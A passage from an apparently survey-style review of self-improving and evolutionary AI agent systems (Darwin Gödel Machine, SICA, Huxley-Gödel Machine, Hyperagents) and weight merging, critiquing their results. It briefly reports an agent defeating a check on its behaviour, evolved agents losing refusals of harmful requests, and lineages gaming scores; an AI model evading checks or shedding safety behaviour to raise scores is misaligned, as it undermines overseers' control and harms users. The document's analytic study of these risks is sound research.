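- every program shown in each prompt, since a form can pass on ideas without being the official parent;
- when a program left the archive or last appeared in a prompt;
- each program's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, to tell new behaviour from new wording.

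GEPA's runs record 1,708 rejected programs, but the other three systems' runs record none, so a researcher would have to infer when one of their programs stopped mattering.

Short runs are a more serious obstacle. If a population holds 25 programs and each proposal replaces one, a generation is 25 proposals, and a filter of 25 generations takes 625 proposals to confirm a single new form. A typical run in the collection produces about 100 programs. At that length a researcher can compare how quickly two settings produce new forms, but can't tell whether new forms have stopped appearing for good.

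### Open-endedness and its observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer sees everything the system has produced up to time t and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T, with an expected error ℓ(t, T).

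- **Novel** means that predictions keep getting worse further ahead. For every T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnable** means that more history helps. If t′ lies between t and T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" gives the example of a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student may find the designs both novel and learnable, while a mouse can't learn from them and a far more knowledgeable being finds nothing new in them. By the same reasoning, a search like AlphaEvolve could be open-ended for a mathematician but not for an observer who can predict the language model's edits.

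The definition includes processes that few people would call inventive. One is a random walk, a number that goes up or down by one at random at each step. The best prediction at time t of its value at time T has an expected squared error of T − t. This error grows as T increases, which makes the walk novel, and shrinks as t approaches T, which makes it learnable. Genotypes drifting without selection behave similarly, and a neutral shadow would subtract this kind of change.

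Hughes and colleagues can reply that the observer also chooses the measure of error, so an observer with no interest in the walk can choose a measure that ignores it. This answers the example, but it requires somebody to decide what is interesting before the measurement starts.

Measuring evolutionary activity similarly requires the researcher to fix the components in advance, as Bedau and colleagues acknowledge, so their statistics may reflect a new kind of component only indirectly. In a language-model search, for example, a researcher who counts control structures could miss a program that keeps its loops and conditions but uses a new mathematical idea in the formula inside them.

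## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive of agents

A measure of novelty can also guide a search while it runs. In novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley presented in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), candidates become parents because they behave differently from earlier ones, however badly they do the task. A score usually measures how close a candidate is to a goal. Novelty search addresses deceptive problems, where the candidates that lead to the goal score worse than candidates that lead nowhere.

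In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that a score can prevent a search from reaching its goal. Their standard example is a simulated robot, steered by an evolving neural network, in a maze with a dead end just below the goal. Evolution that rewards closeness to the goal drives the robots into the dead end and tends to leave them there, because every way out first leads away from the goal. Novelty search, which rewards robots for reaching places that earlier robots had not reached, solved the maze significantly more often.

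A candidate's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, as *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty with objectives, explains:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

Here μ_i is the i-th nearest behaviour to x in an archive of past behaviours. Suppose k is 3 and a behaviour is the point where a robot stops. A robot that stops in the dead end, 1, 1 and 2 units from the nearest archived points, has a novelty of 1.3. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 6, 8 and 10 units from the nearest archived points, has a novelty of 8 and is much more likely to be chosen as a parent, even if it is further from the goal.

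Ignoring the score is inefficient in large spaces, where most new behaviours are useless. In the comparison of 15 language models described earlier, novelty had almost no relation to the final score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses parents partly by score, while keeping every working coding agent as a possible stepping stone.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Nobody can prove that a practical change to a language-model agent is useful, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on benchmarks instead.

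### One iteration

The search starts from one deliberately simple agent with two tools, one that runs commands and one that displays or overwrites whole files. In each iteration, the system chooses a parent from the archive and produces one new agent.

To find a weakness in the parent, the system then gives o1, a separate OpenAI model, the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's code, its failed answer and the benchmark's private tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instruct o1 to propose one general improvement and write it up as an issue, the kind of request that programmers file on the code-sharing site GitHub. The parent implements the request in a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is the child.

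Showing o1 the private tests could leak the answers into the agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this, though in a separate run an agent defeated a check on its behaviour.

The child then takes the tests in stages. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from Python projects, and Polyglot consists mostly of single-file exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, a child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the archive's top two, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, a child that solves over 40% of the first 10 tasks goes on to a set of 50.

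Any child agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive permanently, whatever its score. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) qualified. The archive has no islands or cells. The admission rule does not compare new agents with earlier ones, so it does not require them to differ, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the collection as "interestingly different" stepping stones.

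### What the agent cannot change

An agent can rewrite the code around its language model, but the model itself, the benchmark, the o1 diagnosis step, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive are fixed. An agent therefore gets better at carrying out changes, but the o1 step determines what to change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting agents diagnose themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that some other systems, such as Hyperagents, make the modification procedure editable.

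The design assumes that an agent with a better coding score is also better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch between coding scores and the ability to self-modify. The score is an especially weak guide to that ability on Polyglot, where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet edits the agent but OpenAI's o3-mini solves the test problems. There, the score measures how well the agent's code works with a different model from the one that edits it.

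### The odds of becoming a parent

Each agent in the archive has a weight, and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight:

w_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (α_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

p_i = w_i / Σ_j w_j

Here α_i is the share of benchmark tasks that agent i solves, and n_i is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor rises with the score and equals one half at a score of 50%. The second falls as n_i grows. ShinkaEvolve's parent rule has the same form. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule excludes agents with a perfect score and gives every other agent some chance of being chosen as a parent.

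In this invented example, the archive holds a strong agent with many children, a weaker one with none, and a poor one with two.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Weight | Chance | Chance if children didn't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 27% | 75% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 64% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 0.047 | 0.016 | 9% | 7% |

B is 2.4 times as likely as A to be the next parent. If neither had children, A would be 4.2 times as likely as B. A loses this lead once it has four children.

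Zhang, Hu and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it depends on how many working children an agent has, not on novelty in Lehman and Stanley's sense. An agent that behaves exactly like its parent gets the full bonus as long as it has no working children, and an agent that produces ten broken children in a row keeps the same bonus as before.

### What 80 iterations achieved

Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets of Polyglot tasks, so the final gap probably comes from luck or overfitting in choosing the best agent.

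Zhang, Hu and colleagues also gave the evolved agents other models and other benchmarks.

| Test | Model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
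| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The transfer results for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench are good evidence that it improved generally. It gained 40 points with a newer model and did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved there. The Polyglot agent transferred much less. It gained little more than a point with the two Claude models, which could be noise, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the improvements generalise. Its 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench could also be chance on a test of 200 tasks. In another experiment, a version that evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on all of them.

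Part of the gain comes from the simple starting point. OpenHands, a human-designed open agent, scored 51.0% with the same model on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the search roughly matched existing work. In the starting agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, which suggests that the agent's crude tools were the main limit on its score.

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350, so testing the 41 working agents on 60 tasks each accounts for about $14,000 of the total. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost $5.

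SWE-bench results have also become harder to interpret since 2025. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a human-filtered subset, and wrote that all its tasks are solvable. OpenAI later audited 138 problems from the subset that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these have tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that some of the subset's problems were in leading models' training data. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Faulty tests probably don't explain a 30-point gain, because both agents faced them. Prior exposure is harder to rule out, because an agent that gives its model several attempts also gives it more chances to recall a known fix.

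The 200 tasks also come from only three projects, with 153 from Django and the rest from Sphinx and Astropy.

### What the ablations removed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The first keeps the archive but always uses the starting agent to edit the parent's code, so improvements to the agents don't improve the editing. The second, a greedy version, always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The third has no archive and always edits the latest agent that still works.

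| Version | Who edits | Parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent | Any archived agent, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | The starting agent | Any archived agent, by weight | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | Best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The parent | Latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive barely improved on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot. Zhang, Hu and colleagues take this as support for open-ended exploration. But besides losing variety, this version replaces each agent with the next one that works, regardless of score, so it can't return to a good agent after a bad edit. This makes it similar to the neutral mutation chains of Gurkan and colleagues, with a filter for working code.

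The greedy version separates these effects better because it can return to the best agent but never explores from a weaker one. It recovers about 17 of the 27 points that the version without an archive loses on SWE-bench, and 16 of 24 on Polyglot. Most of the archive's measured benefit therefore comes from keeping the best agent, which a plain hill climber also does.

The remaining 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot may come from stepping stones, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue, or from protection against noise. A greedy search that overrates a lucky agent keeps building on it until another agent scores higher, while a search that uses many parents wastes only some of its proposals on it. Neither explanation requires the archived agents to be diverse, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't measure diversity. A version that drew parents uniformly at random from the archive would show how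 much the selection weights contribute.

The fixed-editor version tests whether self-improvement helps, and its gains tapered off early. Only 32.5% of its new agents could edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. That is 26 working agents instead of 41, so this version had fewer useful attempts as well as a weaker editor. A SWE-bench run of this version, or of the one without an archive, cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system for the same number of iterations. Some of the extra cost comes from better editing, since more working agents means more testing, but a comparison at equal cost could still have narrowed the performance gap.

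These results are quite uncertain. The AI newsletter gonzoml criticised the paper for lacking error bars and confidence intervals. Zhang, Hu and colleagues do report three runs of the full system on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which on 50 tasks is consistent with scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. If the reduced versions varied as little, their single scores of 28% and 30% would be clearly lower, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs of those versions. The greedy version could well vary more, since its result depends heavily on which agent takes an early lead.

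The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no repeated runs on SWE-bench. If both versions were tested on 200 tasks, a 10-point gap between them is about two standard errors, counting chance variation in the test results but not differences between runs. Repeating every version on Polyglot would have been affordable, since testing all 80 agents on 60 tasks costs at most $400, plus the cost of the edits.

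### The winning lineage

The published code changes for the best SWE-bench agent show six edits to the starting agent:

1. It rejects an answer that is empty or changes only test files, and tries again.
2. It can view selected lines of a file.
3. It replaces a passage that occurs exactly once, where it used to overwrite the whole file.
4. It summarises old messages when a conversation becomes too long for the model.
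5. It writes up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model choose one.
6. It shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results, and uses the model as a judge only to break ties.

The last two edits make each task more expensive to run. Selection does not account for cost, so it favours agents that sample more, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Giving the starting agent three attempts and a judge would have been a useful control.

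At iterations 4 and 56, the new agent in this lineage scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier agent. Sakana AI's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, calls these ancestors "instrumental" and notes that simple hill climbing might have discarded them.

These dips resemble the harmful mutations that preceded EQU in Avida, but the evidence is weaker. Lenski and colleagues tested the effect of reversing the harmful mutations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no such test, so the descendants may have succeeded despite the edit that lowered the score. The dips may also be partly artefacts of the scoring. On 60 tasks, the standard error of a score is about five or six points. The mix of tasks also changes between stages, because Sphinx supplies 25 of the first 60 tasks but none of the next 140. A parent's score on 200 tasks is therefore not directly comparable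 with a child's score on 60.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the most weight to the edit that introduced text replacement, in agent 24. They contrast agent 24 with agent 6, which also aimed at finer editing but added options to the old command. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%. They conclude that an archive helps because it lets a search try several implementations of the same idea. However, the code shows that agent 24 had already inherited the line viewer, while agent 6 started from the original tool, so the implementation isn't the only difference.

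The best agents from the two benchmarks also both acquired a `str_replace` command, with parameters `old_str` and `new_str`, and a `view_range` option for reading part of a file. Two separate searches are unlikely to arrive at identical names by chance, so the language models probably supplied a design they had seen in training. If so, the convergence came from the variation operator, and islands can't prevent that kind of convergence.

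Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that agent 24 led to an "explosion" of further innovations, and present this as a benefit of open-ended search. It could equally be the start of a diversity loss, with one lineage taking over the archive. The parent-selection rule encourages this, because it penalises an agent for having children but doesn't penalise the lineage as a whole. With a score of 40.5% and no children, agent 24 has 4.3 times the selection weight of a childless agent 6. If it then has four children with the same score, its own weight falls to a fifth, but each child starts with the weight agent 24 had before, and the five together have 18 times the weight of agent 6. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository links to the model logs from the experiments, so outsiders may be able to trace how many archived agents descend from agent 24 and how much their code differs.

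## Choosing agents by their descendants

Agent 24 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive was valuable mainly for its descendants. Most searches choose parents by score because nobody can see an agent's descendants in advance. But the best-scoring agent may not be the best ancestor, since an agent that solves programming tasks well may still make poor changes to its own code. Biologists similarly distinguish an organism's fitness from its evolvability, the capacity of its lineage to produce useful variation.

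### Always building on the best agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, use the greediest rule. Their system, SICA, keeps every agent in an archive, but the best one so far always makes the next edit. It ranks agents by a utility that combines accuracy with cost and speed per problem:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s)

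An agent that runs out of time on a problem keeps half its utility for that problem. Suppose one agent solves 50% of problems at $2 and 120 seconds per problem, and another solves 40% at $1 and 60 seconds. The first has a utility of 0.60 and the second 0.625, so the less accurate agent becomes the parent.

SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% in a run of 15 iterations that cost about $7,000. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. A drop sets SICA back only one iteration, because the best agent so far makes the next edit. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to faster file editing, which matters more than usual when agents have only five minutes per problem.

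They also noticed that early ideas shaped later ones. Each agent reads the archive before proposing a change, and the proposals tended to be variations on what was already there, so a poor first idea lowered the quality of those that followed. Choosing better parents would not fix this loss of diversity, because every parent reads the same archive.

### How well a score predicts descendants

Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch between an agent's score and its descendants' scores. They ran SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine, and compared each method's estimate of an agent's promise with the best score among that agent's descendants. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use the agent's own score as the estimate. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses results from the agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. For this test, its estimate left out the agent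 and the branch with the best descendant, because including them would have made the prediction circular.

| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade results (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

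These are correlations, and the weighted ones give more weight to estimates based on more tests. By the weighted figures, an agent's own score explains only 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. SICA's run on SWE-bench broke down after 360 tests, and SICA tests every agent on all 60 tasks, so its correlation there is based on about six agents. An agent and its parent often share the same best descendant, so the data points aren't independent. Each method also appears to have been judged on the tree it grew, so the results depend on the shape of the tree as well as the quality of the estimate. Calculating both estimates for the same agents would separate these effects.

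### Clade metaproductivity

Wang and colleagues call the quantity they want to know clade metaproductivity:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over all a′ in C(a)

C(a) is the clade of agent a when the search ends, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. CMP(a) is therefore the expected score of the best agent in that clade, which includes a itself. Exact CMP values would provably be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions, provided that only the final agent counts, tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and proofs use no resources. The proof doesn't cover estimated values, which are all a real search has.

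The estimate pools every test in the clade:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in C(a) / tests taken in C(a)

This is an average, but the definition uses a maximum. The search narrows the gap by giving more tests to agents that do well, so the best members of a clade count most in its average.

At each step, the Huxley-Gödel Machine either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on a single task. It creates an agent whenever the number of agents is no more than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

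The search chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from a beta distribution, a curve that shows which rates are plausible given the test passes and failures of the agent and its descendants. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. An agent with few test results has a wide curve, so it is sometimes chosen by luck, which produces more evidence about it. The search chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses only each agent's own results. As the budget runs out, it multiplies the counts by the total budget divided by the remaining budget. This narrows the curves, so the choices increasingly favor agents with the best results so far.

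In this invented tree, agent A has two children, B and C. D is B's child and E is C's child. Each agent has taken 20 tests.

| Agent | Own tests passed | Clade tests passed | Chance of being the parent, Darwin Gödel Machine | Chance, Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 20 (30%) | 41 of 100 (41%) | 3% | 3% |
| B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 30% | 6% |
| C | 8 of 20 (40%) | 19 of 40 (48%) | 11% | 25% |
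| D | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4% | under 1% |
| E | 11 of 20 (55%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 51% | 65% |

If all five cost the same to run, SICA would choose B every time. The clade estimate ranks B fourth, because its only child did badly, and makes E the favourite. With a tenth of the budget left, E's chance of being chosen would rise to about 95%. The Darwin Gödel Machine also prefers E, because its rule penalises B for having a child, however well the child did. The clade estimate makes a larger difference for C, a mediocre agent with a strong child.

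E has no descendants, so its clade estimate is its own score. The method therefore gives no extra information about the newest agents. One weak child is also little evidence that B makes poor edits.

### Results against the earlier systems

Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
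|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark: 34 against 32 out of 60 on SWE-bench and, judging by the percentages, 18 against 16 out of 59 on Polyglot. The standard error of each difference is about nine percentage points, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper reports no repeated runs, so the order of the three methods could easily be due to chance. The final scores also come from the tasks that guided the search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation against a fixed benchmark may produce agents adapted to it.

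The saving in computing time is large, but the clade estimate may contribute little to it, because only the Huxley-Gödel Machine started a new edit or test as soon as a processor became free. The paper does not test a version with the same scheduling that chose parents by their own scores, so it does not show how much of the saving comes from the clade estimate.

The parallel scheduling also introduced a bias. Easy tasks finish first, so a new agent looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues found that this effect fades only after about 50 tests per agent, but with up to 55 agents sharing 800 tests, the average agent had about 15.

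A larger run gives better evidence that the search improves agents. After 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the best agent using GPT-5 mini solved 61.4%, compared with 53.2% for the starting agent. On 207 tasks from another version of SWE-bench that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. This gain of 11 tasks is a little over one standard error if the two results are independent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the evolved agent. The claim of "human-level" design holds in the sense that the two agents are indistinguishable on this test.

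### Hyperagents

While the Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how a search chooses parents, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes what the parents can edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed step generates each agent's instructions for what to improve. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which solves the problem, with a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The archive, the parent-selection rule and the evaluation stay fixed in the main experiments.

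Making the improvement procedure editable matters most outside programming. An agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, but one that gets better at judging scientific papers does not necessarily. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested agents on two such tasks. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, it had to learn to raise its torso as high as possible, which requires jumping.

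The table shows median test scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
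| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero in paper review, where a coin toss should get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, because its answers were in the wrong format. One agent in the logs accepted 94% of papers and still scored 52%, so much of the rise from 0 to 0.710 comes from learning to answer in the right format, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A median of zero in the ablations means that most of those runs never overcame this problem. An agent that failed the preliminary test in either task also scored zero on the remaining tasks in both. The ablations show that an editable meta agent and an archive help a search recover from a bad start, but they give less evidence about whether either helps afterwards.

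Hyperagents had higher medians than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents scored 26.7%, compared with 30.7% for the original system. The gain is therefore mostly a saving in human labour, because nobody had to write new improvement instructions for each task.

### Whether a learned improvement procedure transfers

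Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a meta agent developed on paper review and robotics could improve agents at a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting agent. They chose which hyperagents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved, giving less weight to gains many generations later. This is close to Wang and colleagues' idea, but here the measure was used only to pick agents after a search had finished.

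| Transferred parts | Improvement after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The benefit clearly came from the meta agent. The transferred meta agents had built tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory of which changes had worked and why. Both seem useful for any task.

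But the starting agent for mathematics also scored zero because of its output format, the same fault as in paper review. The transferred meta agents came from lineages that had already fixed this fault, so some of the 0.63 may come from fixing it again. Repeating the test with a starting agent that already answers in the right format would show how much of the skill is general.

### Traits that nobody scores

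Selection depends on the score, so traits the score doesn't measure can change without affecting which agents survive. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines one such trait, the refusal of harmful requests. The agents in the study change through mechanisms such as accumulated notes, retraining and redesigned workflows, and most don't rewrite their whole code.

A coding agent based on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the notes in its prompt, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling it to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised refusals only to 66.9%.

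The closest case to evolutionary search is AFlow, which searches over workflows, meaning the order in which an agent calls its model and combines the answers. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 iterations, scoring workflows on a coding benchmark, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and had a model choose among them, but the model tended to pick the most detailed answer, which is the most dangerous one when the request is harmful.

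This structure alone could explain the fall. If the three answers were independent and the workflow refused only when all three did, it would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests. Selection favoured the three-answer design because it solves more programming problems, and the loss of refusals was a side effect. The best SWE-bench agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine acquired a similar design, in which it generates up to three solutions and uses a model to choose between them, so the same side effect is plausible there.

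The trait also declines at different speeds. When Shao and colleagues retrained models on the models' own output for 200 steps, safety scores fell gradually. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, but its behavior had deteriorated sharply by round 60, after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The second result comes from ten test questions in one simulation, but it suggests that occasional checks could miss when an agent changes.

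These experiments compare agents before and after, so they can't always separate the effect of experience from the effect of a longer prompt. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) has a better control: it compares prompts that express values, such as openness or conservation, with a placebo prompt and with no prompt. On a task of fitting formulas to data, agents with the openness prompt built solvers of about 2,020 lines, compared with 1,090 for the placebo and 1,050 for no prompt. This shows that the content of the prompt changed what the agents built. Longer solvers also tended to score better.

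Lineages can also evolve traits that engineers would normally consider faults. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes lineages of models that train on their own output under selection by their environment. In two lineages, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell to zero while overall performance rose. The paper attributes this to the models learning to use failed attempts to gain more time for experiments.

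Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark, so that an agent has to pass them before it edits the next one. This would stop the drift in whatever the tests cover, but it would also make safety part of the score, and candidates could exploit that part like any other.

### Whether improvement compounds

Improvement compounds if better agents also produce better successors. The evidence so far suggests that improvement levels off instead, at least for agents whose underlying model stays fixed. SICA barely improved on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its reasoning model alone already scored 87% and 79% on them, while the full agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

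Some of the largest gains also come from agents that started out weak. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports rises of 30 points for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 36 for SICA, while Live-SWE-agent, which creates tools as it works, went from 70.6% to 75.4%. The methods and test sets differ, but an agent that starts at 70% has fewer obvious faults to fix.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) finds that the gains from automatically designed agents rarely justify the cost of designing and running them. It also finds that using an evolutionary method to choose which earlier agents to show the designer raised performance but made the resulting agents behave more alike.

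*Hyperagents* provides the most direct test of compounding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues continued the search on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, starting either from transferred hyperagents or from the original agent. The medians were 0.640 and 0.610 respectively, which were not significantly different. The transferred hyperagents' head start, worth 0.63 after 50 iterations with a frozen meta agent, nearly disappeared once both searches could improve their own procedures for longer. Transfer plausibly saves time without raising the level a search eventually reaches. The search also slightly improved a strong human-designed grader, from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, which includes problems that had guided the search.

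Hyperagents might improve faster if they could also edit the rule that chooses parents. In early experiments that allowed this, the rules they found beat random choice but not the hand-designed rule, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. The same article mentions a longer run by the Chinese company MiniMax, which reportedly had its M2.7 model improve its own training process over more than 100 rounds. It gives no scores by round, so readers cannot tell whether later rounds helped more than early ones.

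In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer-reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. They find no demonstration of reliably accelerating improvement.

A flattening score can't show whether improvements to the procedure compound, because scores have a ceiling and independent sampling flattens too. Researchers could test this by extending the 50-iteration transfer test. They would save the meta agent at several points in a long search, such as iterations 0, 50, 100 and 200, and have each one improve the same starting agent with the same budget. If the improvements compound, each saved meta agent should improve the starting agent more than the previous one did. *Hyperagents* compares only the original meta agent with one selected from each completed run, so it shows that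 the procedure improved at least once.

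## Evolving models by merging their weights

Model merging evolves a language model's weights, which stay fixed when agents rewrite their own code. Merging needs no further training, so nearly all the compute in an evolutionary search goes into testing the merged models.

### Why averaging can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated neural networks usually produces a network that performs poorly. Consider a toy network with two weights that computes f(x) = (w₁x)² + (w₂x)². The weights (4, 0) and (0, 4) both give 16x², because the order of the two units doesn't matter, but their average, (2, 2), gives 8x². Large networks have thousands of interchangeable units, and networks that start from different random weights end up with them in different orders.

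Models fine-tuned from the same ancestor, each on its own data, mostly avoid this problem. They start from the same weights, which usually change only a little, so their units stay in the same order. The error also tends to stay low along the straight line between their weights, so averaging two such models usually gives another good model.

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) separated these effects in small image classifiers. Averaging two networks trained on one task from different random starts raised the error by 0.04, but by only 0.001 once Gilestro matched their units. For two networks that had learned conflicting labels for the same images, matching barely helped (0.502 before, 0.497 after). Longer separate training did no harm. Networks that had learned different classes, and had trained apart for up to 6.4 times as long as their ancestor, each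 scored about 0.50 alone, while their average scored 0.955. In these tests, merging failed when the parents gave different answers for the same input, regardless of the distance between their weights.

### Formulas and interference

Linear merging takes a weighted average of two models:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

A more flexible method works with task vectors, the changes that fine-tuning made to a common ancestor. The task vector of model k is τ_k = θ_k − θ_base, and the merged model is

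θ_new = θ_base + Σ λ_k τ_k

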